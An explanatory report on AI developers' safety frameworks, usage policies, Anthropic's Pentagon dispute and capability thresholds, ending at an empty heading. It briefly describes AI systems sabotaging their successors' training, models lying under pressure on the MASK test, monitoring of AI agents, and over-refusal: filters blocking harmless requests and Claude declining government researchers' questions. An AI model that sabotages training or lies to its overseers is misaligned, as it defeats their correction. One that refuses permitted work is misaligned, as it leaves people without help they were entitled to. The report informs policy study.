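# Safety Frameworks Written by AI Developers: Content, Scope and Incentives

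## What AI developers' safety frameworks are and where they came from

A safety framework is a public document in which a company that builds AI models sets its own rules for limiting the harm those models can do. The company also judges when the rules apply and can change them. California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now call for one kind of safety framework from the largest developers, but the practice began voluntarily and the companies still decide most of the content.

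Frontier safety frameworks deal with catastrophic risks from a developer's most capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve of these documents, describes them as policies on how a company identifies, assesses and mitigates such risks. Each company decides what counts as catastrophic. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) set the threshold at devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have occurred without the model. Other documents cover much smaller harms, such as a chatbot helping a student cheat.

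Two technical terms come up often. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, or can help a person do, ideally by bringing out its full ability.

### One request, five documents

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for step-by-step help growing a pathogen that could start a pandemic. Five documents are relevant to that request, and people often confuse them.

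The usage policy binds customers and users, who accept its list of forbidden and restricted uses when they take up the service. Asking for a forbidden use breaks the policy even if the model refuses or is too weak to help. The company enforces the policy against the customer, for instance by closing the account.

A behaviour specification covers the model's own conduct, including whether it refuses a request, what it offers instead and how it treats a microbiology student with a similar question. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are the best-known examples. A specification applies to every conversation, but it binds the model only loosely, because the developer trains the model to follow the text and may fall short. A rule about pathogens is therefore a training target and does not guarantee a refusal. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026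 and conceded, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

The frontier safety framework binds the company, and the request itself sets nothing off. What matters is whether the model could give a would-be attacker real help, and the company may learn that from an evaluation months before anyone outside can type a question. The usual form is an if-then commitment: if a model reaches a described level of dangerous ability (a capability threshold), the company will put certain safeguards in place, a safeguard being any measure that lowers the risk from the model. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) works through almost exactly this case. If a model could walk a terrorist through biology protocols, the developer would need to ensure

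- that no user, inside or outside the company, can get such help, whether through usage restrictions, monitoring or very reliable refusals;
- that its security is good enough to stop malicious actors from stealing the weights.

If a developer could not ensure that a model would be used safely, it would have to prevent all use of the model, including by its own staff (internal deployment). If it could not ensure that the model's weights were secure, it would have to protect them as well as it could and build no more models with comparable abilities until its security was adequate.

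The refusal therefore appears in both the behaviour specification, as the way the model ought to act, and the frontier safety framework, as one of several safeguards. Under the framework, the company needs evidence that the refusal works against people trying to get round it.

A system card is a report on a model's tests and safeguards that the developer publishes when it releases the model. It sets no rules. In the pathogen case, an outsider would look there for the results of the biology evaluations and what the company did about them. OpenAI has said it will publish separate reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards with each launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Zhu (2026) excludes system cards from *Silent Revision*, a study of how developers revise their frameworks, because they record how things stood at one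 point in time.

A risk report is a developer's regular assessment of the overall risk from all its models, released or internal. The pathogen question therefore becomes how likely anyone is to get serious help from any model the company runs, with every safeguard counted. Anthropic made these reports part of its policy in 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi puts the interval at three to six months. Like a system card, a risk report binds no one by itself, although a company can promise in its framework to produce one.

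A developer may address a harm in a document other than its frontier safety framework. OpenAI left persuasion out of its framework when it revised it in April 2025, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the Model Spec and limits on use would address it instead. Someone who reads only the framework may wrongly conclude that some subjects have no rules.

A document's title is not a reliable sign of whether it is a developer's main safety framework. Microsoft calls its frontier safety framework the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) used the same title for a document on how its practices line up with new legal requirements, and said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework for legal purposes.

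### From a nonprofit's proposal to the Seoul commitments

The idea of the frontier safety framework came from outside the companies. In 2023 ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, was advising several parties on what it called responsible scaling policies. In such a policy, a developer would state what level of capability it could handle safely with its current safeguards, and under what conditions it would stop deploying models or making them more capable until the safeguards improved. The team, which became the independent nonprofit METR in December 2023, wanted each policy to specify five things: the limits, the protections, the evaluation procedure, the response if capabilities exceeded the protections, and some way for others to check that the developer had kept its commitments.

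METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry. It argued that if evaluations decide when to stop, development will halt where dangerous abilities appear and continue where they do not. METR acknowledged that this argument depends heavily on the evaluations being accurate. It said the science was very new, and nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. In October 2023, after readers worried that it was offering these policies in place of regulation, METR edited the page to say that it was not.

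Anthropic moved first. Its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its explanation, and in the announcement Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. The company borrowed its ladder of AI Safety Levels from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. In Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which welcomed the British government's support for the same idea, the company singled out one promise as perhaps the most notable. It would pause scaling, or delay a release, whenever its ability to build stronger models outstripped its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. (Version 3.0 of the policy loosened that promise in February 2026.)

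OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which it described as a living document on how it would track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Three developers therefore had frameworks when the AI Seoul Summit opened four days later.

On the summit's first day, 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, they included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks. According to the UK Government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, they also promised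 that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. Four more companies joined later.

Naver published a framework in June 2024 and the coding start-up Magic in July. Few others followed until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to the dates in Zhu's collection, seven developers published frameworks between 3 and 17 February, though xAI's was only a draft. The timing suggests that the summit acted as a deadline, but we can't tell from it whether those companies would otherwise have published later or not at all.

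By March 2025, METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covered twelve companies, up from three the year before. Eight of the twenty signatories were missing. METR's index of published documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. These six include all three Chinese signatories. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR compiled the list in or before late 2025, and some of these companies may have published frameworks since.

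### The frameworks in force in late 2026

The number was still twelve in September 2026, when Zhu collected every public version he could find. He searched only developers that had answered the Seoul call, so he would have missed any newcomer outside that group. The table uses his dates.

| Developer | Frontier safety framework | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | unrevised |
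| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 3.4, July 2026 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | unrevised |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | unrevised |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | July 2024 | unrevised |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework (at first, Frontier AI Framework) | February 2025 | 2, April 2026 |
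| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | February 2026 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | June 2024 | 2.0, July 2026 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | February 2025 | unrevised |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 2, April 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (its title in 2025) | February 2025, as a draft | June 2026 |

"Unrevised" means that the developer has issued no new labelled version. Five of the twelve companies have unrevised frameworks, written when the best models could do far less. Much of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is also older than its entry suggests, going back to 2023. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out in it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

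The frameworks differ widely. When METR compared the twelve documents in December 2025, before several of the revisions in the table, it found safeguards on deployment in all of them, capability thresholds in nine, and conditions for halting the development of a model in eight. The risks in Cohere's document included malware, insecure code and unlawful discrimination. These are real harms but mostly well short of a catastrophe, so the document fits the definition of a frontier safety framework only loosely. A framework can also have the usual parts without making firm commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found commitments so vague that an outsider would struggle to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

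### Four bodies that recur

METR proposed the idea of safety frameworks, advised companies on them, and now indexes them, with a notice that indexing is not endorsement. It also tests models before release and does external review, in which outsiders assess a framework or how a company applies it. METR's *Updates* for 2026 include reviews of sections of Anthropic's February and August risk reports and stress tests of the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. These roles give METR unusual access and expertise, but they also mean that it is judging a practice it helped invent.

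The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is a government body that tests advanced models. Its access to them has depended on developers' goodwill. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

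OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models (the routes by which a capability could lead to severe harm) from which OpenAI derives its thresholds. It also makes recommendations to management, which decides. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board sits above the group. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its determinations about whether protections suffice "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the committee. This wording does not specify how many determinations are reviewed or overseen in this way.

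The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect members of the company's board. As thezvi reads the 2026 policy, the trust, like the chief executive and the board, can veto a big advance in capabilities. He counts that veto among the policy's most important soft commitments, and adds that Anthropic can change the policy at any time.

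## What developers forbid or restrict their users from doing

Usage policies cover topics ranging from plagiarism to nerve agents. These policies were common by 2024, when Kevin Klyman collected them from 30 developers for *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* and counted 127 distinct restrictions. He found that the developers alone decided what was acceptable and rarely disclosed how they enforced their rules.

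Anthropic's policy is among the more detailed. The version in force since 12 November 2026 fills 17 pages, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026), and its rules work in quite different ways.

### Bans, conditions and exemptions

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* opens with 15 sections of prohibitions that apply to all users and purposes. Even a licensed arms manufacturer may not use Claude to design weapons, though the policy forbids acquiring, selling or transferring them only when doing so is illegal. The manufacturer could still use Claude to run its payroll, because Anthropic restricts uses rather than whole industries.

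Anthropic permits other uses on conditions. It lists eleven "High-risk Areas" in which a recommendation from Claude can seriously affect someone: law, medicine, personal finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status. In these areas, a qualified person must review the recommendation before anyone relies or acts on it. The reviewer must have the training or experience to judge the recommendation, a licence where the law requires one, and the authority to change the recommendation. The customer must also tell the person affected that AI was involved.

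Anthropic requires a landlord who uses Claude to rank rental applications to tell applicants about the AI and to have someone competent to judge applications review the ranking before acting on it. These conditions don't apply when a tenant asks Claude what eviction law says, because that is general information. They are also looser when a decision favors the person affected. Where the law allows, an insurer may pay a claim in full without human review, but a reduced payment needs a reviewer. It is less clear what should happen when someone asks Claude to interpret their own blood test. Anthropic counts that as a high-risk use, but the answer goes directly to the person relying on it.

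These conditions have changed. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic said they applied only to consumer-facing output, not to dealings between businesses. The 2026 conditions also protect people who never see the output, such as a job applicant whom an employer screens out. But Rijo points out that Anthropic has removed automatically generated news and media content, which used to require human review and disclosure, from the high-risk list.

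A prohibited use remains prohibited when a human reviews the model's output. Anthropic, for example, bans using Claude to suggest whom the police should investigate, charge or arrest, even if a detective checks every suggestion.

Vetted customers can get exemptions from some safeguards. Anthropic, for example, lets customers apply for adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. A security researcher who attacks a system with its owner's permission isn't breaking the usage policy, but may still run into an automatic filter that stops harmless requests along with harmful ones. The cyber programme can loosen that filter for the researcher without changing the policy.

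In contracts with some government customers, Anthropic may tailor its usage restrictions to the agency's mission and legal powers if it judges that the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate. The published policy has no further criteria for that judgement.

Finally, some rules are enforced mostly by the model itself. Since November Anthropic has forbidden "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026) reports that the company means extreme cases, in which a user is repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, criticism, dark fiction and model testing remain allowed. Anthropic has not published a full definition of abuse. Claude enforces the rule mainly by ending the conversation, and according to The Insider's *Anthropic запретила грубое общение с ИИ Claude*,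 the company did not specify whether it would also use penalties such as account bans.

Anthropic first let some Claude models end abusive conversations in August 2025, saying it was highly uncertain whether its models had any moral status and that this was an easy precaution in case they did. The new rule against abusive behavior drew some mockery and a more serious complaint. Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026) quotes the journalist Kat Tenbarge, who said technology companies would moderate violence against AI before violence against women and minorities. This is wrong about Anthropic's rules, since the same section bans harassment and non-consensual intimate imagery, but it could still be right about where companies put their effort. The law firm Marks & Clerk, in *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), expects the rule to have less impact than the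 headlines suggest, because Claude could already leave such conversations.

### Five uses under five companies' rules

The table compares Anthropic's current rules with older versions of four other policies: OpenAI's usage policies (October 2025), Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy (December 2024), Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama 4 models (April 2025), and xAI's acceptable use policy (January 2025). Any of the four may have changed since, so the table is a better guide to the companies' approaches than to their exact current terms.

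| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta (Llama 4) | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bans designing, making or testing any weapon, including targeting software | Bans developing, procuring or using weapons, conventional ones included | No separate ban; general bans on violence and illegal activity | Bans military and warfare uses and weapon development | Names biological, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction |
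| Surveillance | Bans tracking people without consent and building tools for it | Bans face-recognition databases without consent and live biometric identification in public by police | Bans tracking or monitoring people without consent | Bans collecting or inferring sensitive data without the consent the law requires | General rule against violating privacy |
| Election influence | Bans deception, impersonation and voter suppression | Bans campaigning and lobbying as well as interference | Bans deceptive claims about democratic processes | General ban on disinformation | No separate rule |
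| Sexual content | Bans all explicit content | Bans sexual violence and non-consensual content; no general ban | Bans content made for pornography or sexual gratification | Bans exploitation and solicitation; no general ban | Bans pornographic likenesses of people and any sexualisation of children; no general ban |
| Autonomous physical action | Allows it with a human able to stop the machine and independent safety limits | Requires human review of high-stakes decisions, including on critical infrastructure | Requires human supervision of some high-risk decisions; nothing specific to machines | Bans operating heavy machinery, transport or critical infrastructure where it risks injury | Restricts high-stakes automated decisions that affect safety |

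No company is the strictest on every topic. In 2025, OpenAI's rules prohibited using its models to write a candidate's honest fundraising email, which Anthropic's current rules allow. Anthropic's rules prohibit erotic short stories, which did not by themselves break OpenAI's usage policies. A short policy can still be strict, because a general ban on illegal activity covers a great deal. But such a ban does not cover harmful activities that are legal, as designing conventional weapons is in most countries.

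Anthropic extended its weapons section in November. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* (2026) reports that the ban now explicitly covers guidance and control software, the components that make weapons work, and the arming of drones. According to The Insider, Anthropic said it made the change because people had repeatedly tried to use Claude for such software.

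Anthropic's new conditions on physical action apply when hardware, such as an unarmed delivery drone, acts on Claude's output without human approval and could hurt someone. Anthropic lists six categories of such action, from moving through shared space to operating on the human body. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time. The machine must also stop, or hold a safe state, if it loses its connection to Claude. Limits on speed, force, temperature or dose must come from the equipment itself or from a controller that doesn't depend on the model.

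That last requirement matters most if the model is wrong or someone has manipulated it. A supervisor may react too slowly to stop a robot arm, but an independent speed limit works even if Claude sends a dangerous command and nobody notices. The rule doesn't cover household devices that can cause nothing worse than discomfort, or code that a qualified person checks before a machine runs it.

### Deceptive campaigns and elections

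Anthropic described most of the November revision as clarification. In its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company said it had seen state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Its policy already prohibited this, but the rules were scattered across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Anthropic merged them into one section on deceptive campaigns, which treats political and commercial deception alike.

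The merged section bans fake personas and reviews, hidden sponsorship of messages meant to sway opinion, and networks of outlets that pretend to be independent of one another. It also bans building tools for such campaigns or selling them as a service. For the first time, it names the practice of seeding the sources that search engines and AI systems draw their answers from with content that misrepresents its origin. For instance, someone might set up ten supposedly unrelated websites that all recommend the same supplement, so that a chatbot finds ten sources in agreement. Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* cautions that the older policy did not necessarily permit this just because Anthropic hadn't named it.

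Anthropic has loosened its rules on elections twice. It used to prohibit all lobbying and campaign content, which it defended as appropriate while the risks were unknown. Users complained that the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. In 2025 the company narrowed it to deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters. In November 2026, nine days after the US midterm elections, it also dropped the blanket ban on personalised targeting. According to Engadget, it did so because that ban could have blocked harmless work such as translating voter guides or telling voters how to fix a problem with their ballot.

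The rules still prohibit deceptive targeting and misuse of personal data. But they now appear to allow a campaign to write a different, truthful message for each voter using lawfully obtained data. This goes much further than allowing the translation of voter guides, and a narrow exception for voter information would have solved the problem Anthropic described.

### How companies enforce the rules

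When customers use a model over the internet, every request passes through the developer's systems. Anthropic runs filters that block some outputs as Claude produces them, though a block doesn't by itself mean that the user has broken a rule. Its Safeguards Team monitors for violations, and if the company suspects one, it can warn the customer, slow or limit the service, or suspend or close the account.

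The word "suspect" is new: the 2025 version, as Rijo points out, said Anthropic might act if it learned of a violation. The lower standard allows the company to act against a fraud in progress, but it also means an innocent customer could lose service on weaker evidence. Anthropic added two milder penalties in the same revision, a warning and a limit on use, which may reduce the harm to such customers somewhat.

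In September 2026 Anthropic published examples of its enforcement. In one, it traced about 70 websites posing as independent local news outlets to an advertising agency in France. According to Search Engine Journal, the network had published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, and most of the articles attracted few real readers. Anthropic removed the Claude account and banned the organisation behind it. The Insider reports that Anthropic also blocked four accounts that employees and contractors of Russian state media had used to prepare material for outlets including RT and Sputnik. These cases show that the company can catch organised misuse, but they come from its own reporting, and outsiders cannot tell how many similar operations it missed.

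Businesses that build on a model take on some of the risk. A company whose customer-service chatbot runs on Claude may be responsible for what its users type, and Marks & Clerk advise such companies to check that their own terms cover conduct that would break Anthropic's. Anthropic's usage policy also applies to agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic's *Using agents according to our usage policy* gives examples of prohibited uses, including flooding a crisis helpline with messages and manipulating an online poll.

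Very little of this works on a model whose weights people can download, because the developer's filters and monitoring don't come with the weights and there is no account to close. Refusals are harder to remove because they are trained into the model, but a skilled user can usually train them away.

The only remaining control is the licence. Meta's licence for Llama 4 incorporates its usage policy and allows Meta to end the user's rights after a breach, at which point the user must delete the model. But Meta first has to find out about the breach, and then it needs a court that can enforce the licence against the person responsible. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them linked to the People's Liberation Army, had built a military intelligence tool on an early Llama model. Meta replied that the use was unauthorised and broke its policy, but had no technical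 means of stopping it.

Such a licence probably does influence large companies, which have lawyers and can be sued. The same month, Meta announced that it would let American national security agencies and their contractors use Llama despite its ban on military applications. Such an exception is useful only to an organisation that intended to follow the licence.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

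Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. The two later fell out over who should decide how the military may use Claude.

Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeals court's opinion, describes them as bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Both are much narrower than Anthropic's public policy, which bars customers from designing weapons or from tracking anyone without consent.

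In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 27 February Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He made the formal determination on 3 March, and on 6 March the Department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

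The Department argued that the law already limits what the military may do and that a supplier should not add its own limits, since officials, unlike a software company, answer to elected leaders and the courts. It also feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence for this concern: Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that an operation the Department might carry out would break its terms.

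Amodei gave a different reason for each restriction in his public statement of 26 February. He argued that today's AI was not reliable enough to run weapons without human involvement. He said surveillance law had not kept up with AI. American agencies can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI can combine these into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. If he is right, allowing "any lawful use" permits the surveillance that the restriction was meant to prevent.

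A government can reasonably refuse to buy a tool whose maker may object to its use during a war, just as a company can refuse to sell on terms it thinks dangerous. Normally they would stop doing business with each other. The designation went further by also keeping other companies from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Other developers accepted the Department's wording. xAI agreed in February to let the military use its Grok models for any lawful purpose on classified systems. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified use within hours of Hegseth's announcement. OpenAI says its contract allows all lawful purposes but prohibits domestic mass surveillance and bars the model from directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Department policy requires human control. OpenAI also kept control of its filters.

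OpenAI's two restrictions resemble Anthropic's, but its limit on weapons follows the government's own rules. OpenAI said the contract held the Department to the rules in force at signing, so later changes could not loosen the limit. Anthropic wanted limits that would apply even to uses that the law and Department policy allowed.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on the first statute. She found the designation both invalid under that statute and unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about AI, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

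The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority rejected Anthropic's argument that the law required malice, and found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates to it. By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented and, according to Steptoe, read the law as requiring malicious intent.

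The two courts also disagreed about motive. Judge Lin saw the designation as punishment for speech, while the appeals court majority attributed it to the failed contract talks. The majority decided that Hegseth could reasonably treat Anthropic's restrictions as a security risk, a question on which judges defer heavily to the government. It did not hold that the restrictions were unlawful, or that a developer must sell for every lawful use.

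Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. In their brief, which MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes, they argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before the required review, and that developers will hesitate to adopt safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a blacklisting. (How government pressure affects what developers write comes up again in the section on incentives.)

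On 18 November, the administration opposed the request for a rehearing, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

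Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, repeated on 20 November that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. In remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Anthropic's public policy contains both bans, but neither is one of the two restrictions the court described. Michael said the military no longer used Claude for "war activities". Earlier in the year, after talks with Anthropic had collapsed, the military had used Claude to support operations in the Iran war.

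## The capability levels that trigger extra precautions

In a frontier safety framework, a developer usually reserves its most demanding precautions for models that reach a capability threshold, whereas usage policies apply to every customer from the first request. If the developer describes the threshold vaguely, it can keep concluding that its models haven't reached it. A precise threshold may be based on something that is easy to measure but has little to do with the danger.

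### From a threat model to a threshold

To set a threshold, a developer starts with a threat model, an account of who might do what harm and by what route. The developer then identifies the main barrier that stops people from doing that harm today, and defines the threshold as the ability that would remove it. The developer must also decide what evidence would show that a model has this ability.

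Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons because it covers two kinds of attacker. The first is a person or small group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants to make a known weapon. Their main barrier is skill. A model crosses the threshold for this group, called CB-1, if it can significantly help them make or obtain, and then use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe.

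The other attacker is a well-funded team, perhaps with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from leading universities. This team can already do difficult laboratory work. But to develop a new weapon capable of causing an event at least as bad as COVID-19, it would have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, most of whom would presumably refuse. A model crosses CB-2 if it can replace that specialist at every stage, from designing the agent to spreading it.

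A model can therefore be well past one threshold but short of the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model above CB-1 and, "with some uncertainty", below CB-2.

Showing that a model has reached a capability level is harder than defining the level. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, Anthropic gave 32 participants 16 hours to work on one of two research scenarios with the model's help. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare-earth elements. Both were presumably stand-ins for weapons work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the results. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in the time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions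 made with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how new its minor variations on existing work were.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2, and Mowshowitz agrees. The feasibility score is the most relevant result, because much of a specialist's value is in knowing which ideas will work. Mowshowitz complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have crossed the threshold. He also doubts that this kind of test will identify the decisive model in advance, since each new model does only a little better than the last.

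If a developer compares each model only with the one before it, a long run of small improvements may never appear to cross a threshold. A fixed baseline helps with this problem. Anthropic therefore compares CB-2 capabilities with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework compares its lower biological threshold with the tools available in 2021.

Some threat models have no human attacker. Another of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting consequences, for instance by tampering with the training of their successors. The threshold depends partly on how the systems are used, since it covers only those that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A company could therefore cross it by giving an existing model more access, without training a new one.

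### Three companies' thresholds side by side

OpenAI sets two capability levels in each field. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at the Critical level could open new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, but its biology threshold is closer to OpenAI's High level than to OpenAI's Critical level.

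The table paraphrases version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's framework (April 2025) and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's (September 2025). Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 in April 2026, so its current wording may differ.

| Field | Anthropic | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic training to make and use a known weapon. CB-2: replaces the rare specialist needed for a novel one | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a regulated or novel biological threat with no human involved | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
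| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or runs novel attacks on such targets from a general goal | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles, plausibly in large part through automation | Is worth a very good mid-career research engineer as assistant to every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Is a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, or could automate any Google team working on AI at comparable cost |

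The most obvious gap is cybersecurity in Anthropic's policy. The company tests its models' cyber abilities extensively and restricts what most customers can do with them, but no level of cyber ability triggers extra precautions under the policy.

Google DeepMind bases its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks on expected harm, so it has to estimate what a model can do, how many people would misuse it, and with what results. Expected harm is arguably the right quantity to use, but outsiders can hardly check it. OpenAI's thresholds mostly describe abilities, which testers can try to demonstrate, although a model may have a dangerous ability that few people would use for harm.

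Google DeepMind sets an alert level below each threshold. A model that reaches the alert level might cross the threshold before the next round of testing, so the company looks at that model more closely.

### Benchmarks as thresholds

A few developers have set numerical thresholds instead. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, chose a score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of programming-contest problems. Its July 2024 policy said that once a model passed that threshold, Magic would add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to the policy before substantial further development or a public release. Other developers had done this work in advance.

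Such a rule is easy to check, and a company can't reinterpret it under pressure. But a model's score on contest problems may not show whether it could help someone grow a virus. The threshold also becomes outdated quickly. Leading models passed 50% long ago, and Magic has not revised its policy.

xAI's numbers measure something else. In its framework of August 2025 (it has published a newer version since), xAI would accept a model for release if it answered fewer than one in 20 requests of a kind xAI restricts. It also wanted a model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. A model that knows a great deal about pathogens can pass the test on requests by refusing to talk about them. These are therefore thresholds for behaviour after safeguards, and someone who gets round the refusals still has the full ability of the model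 to draw on. The limit on lying also looks very loose, since a model that lied in 49% of the tests would meet it.

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. It argued that fixed tests can miss new risks or trigger precautions too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. It also dropped a rule requiring a sixfold safety buffer between the models it had tested and a dangerous one, because the science was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. These are good reasons not to use a numerical threshold like Magic's, but the changes also give Anthropic much more discretion.

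### The arithmetic of Anthropic's AI-research threshold

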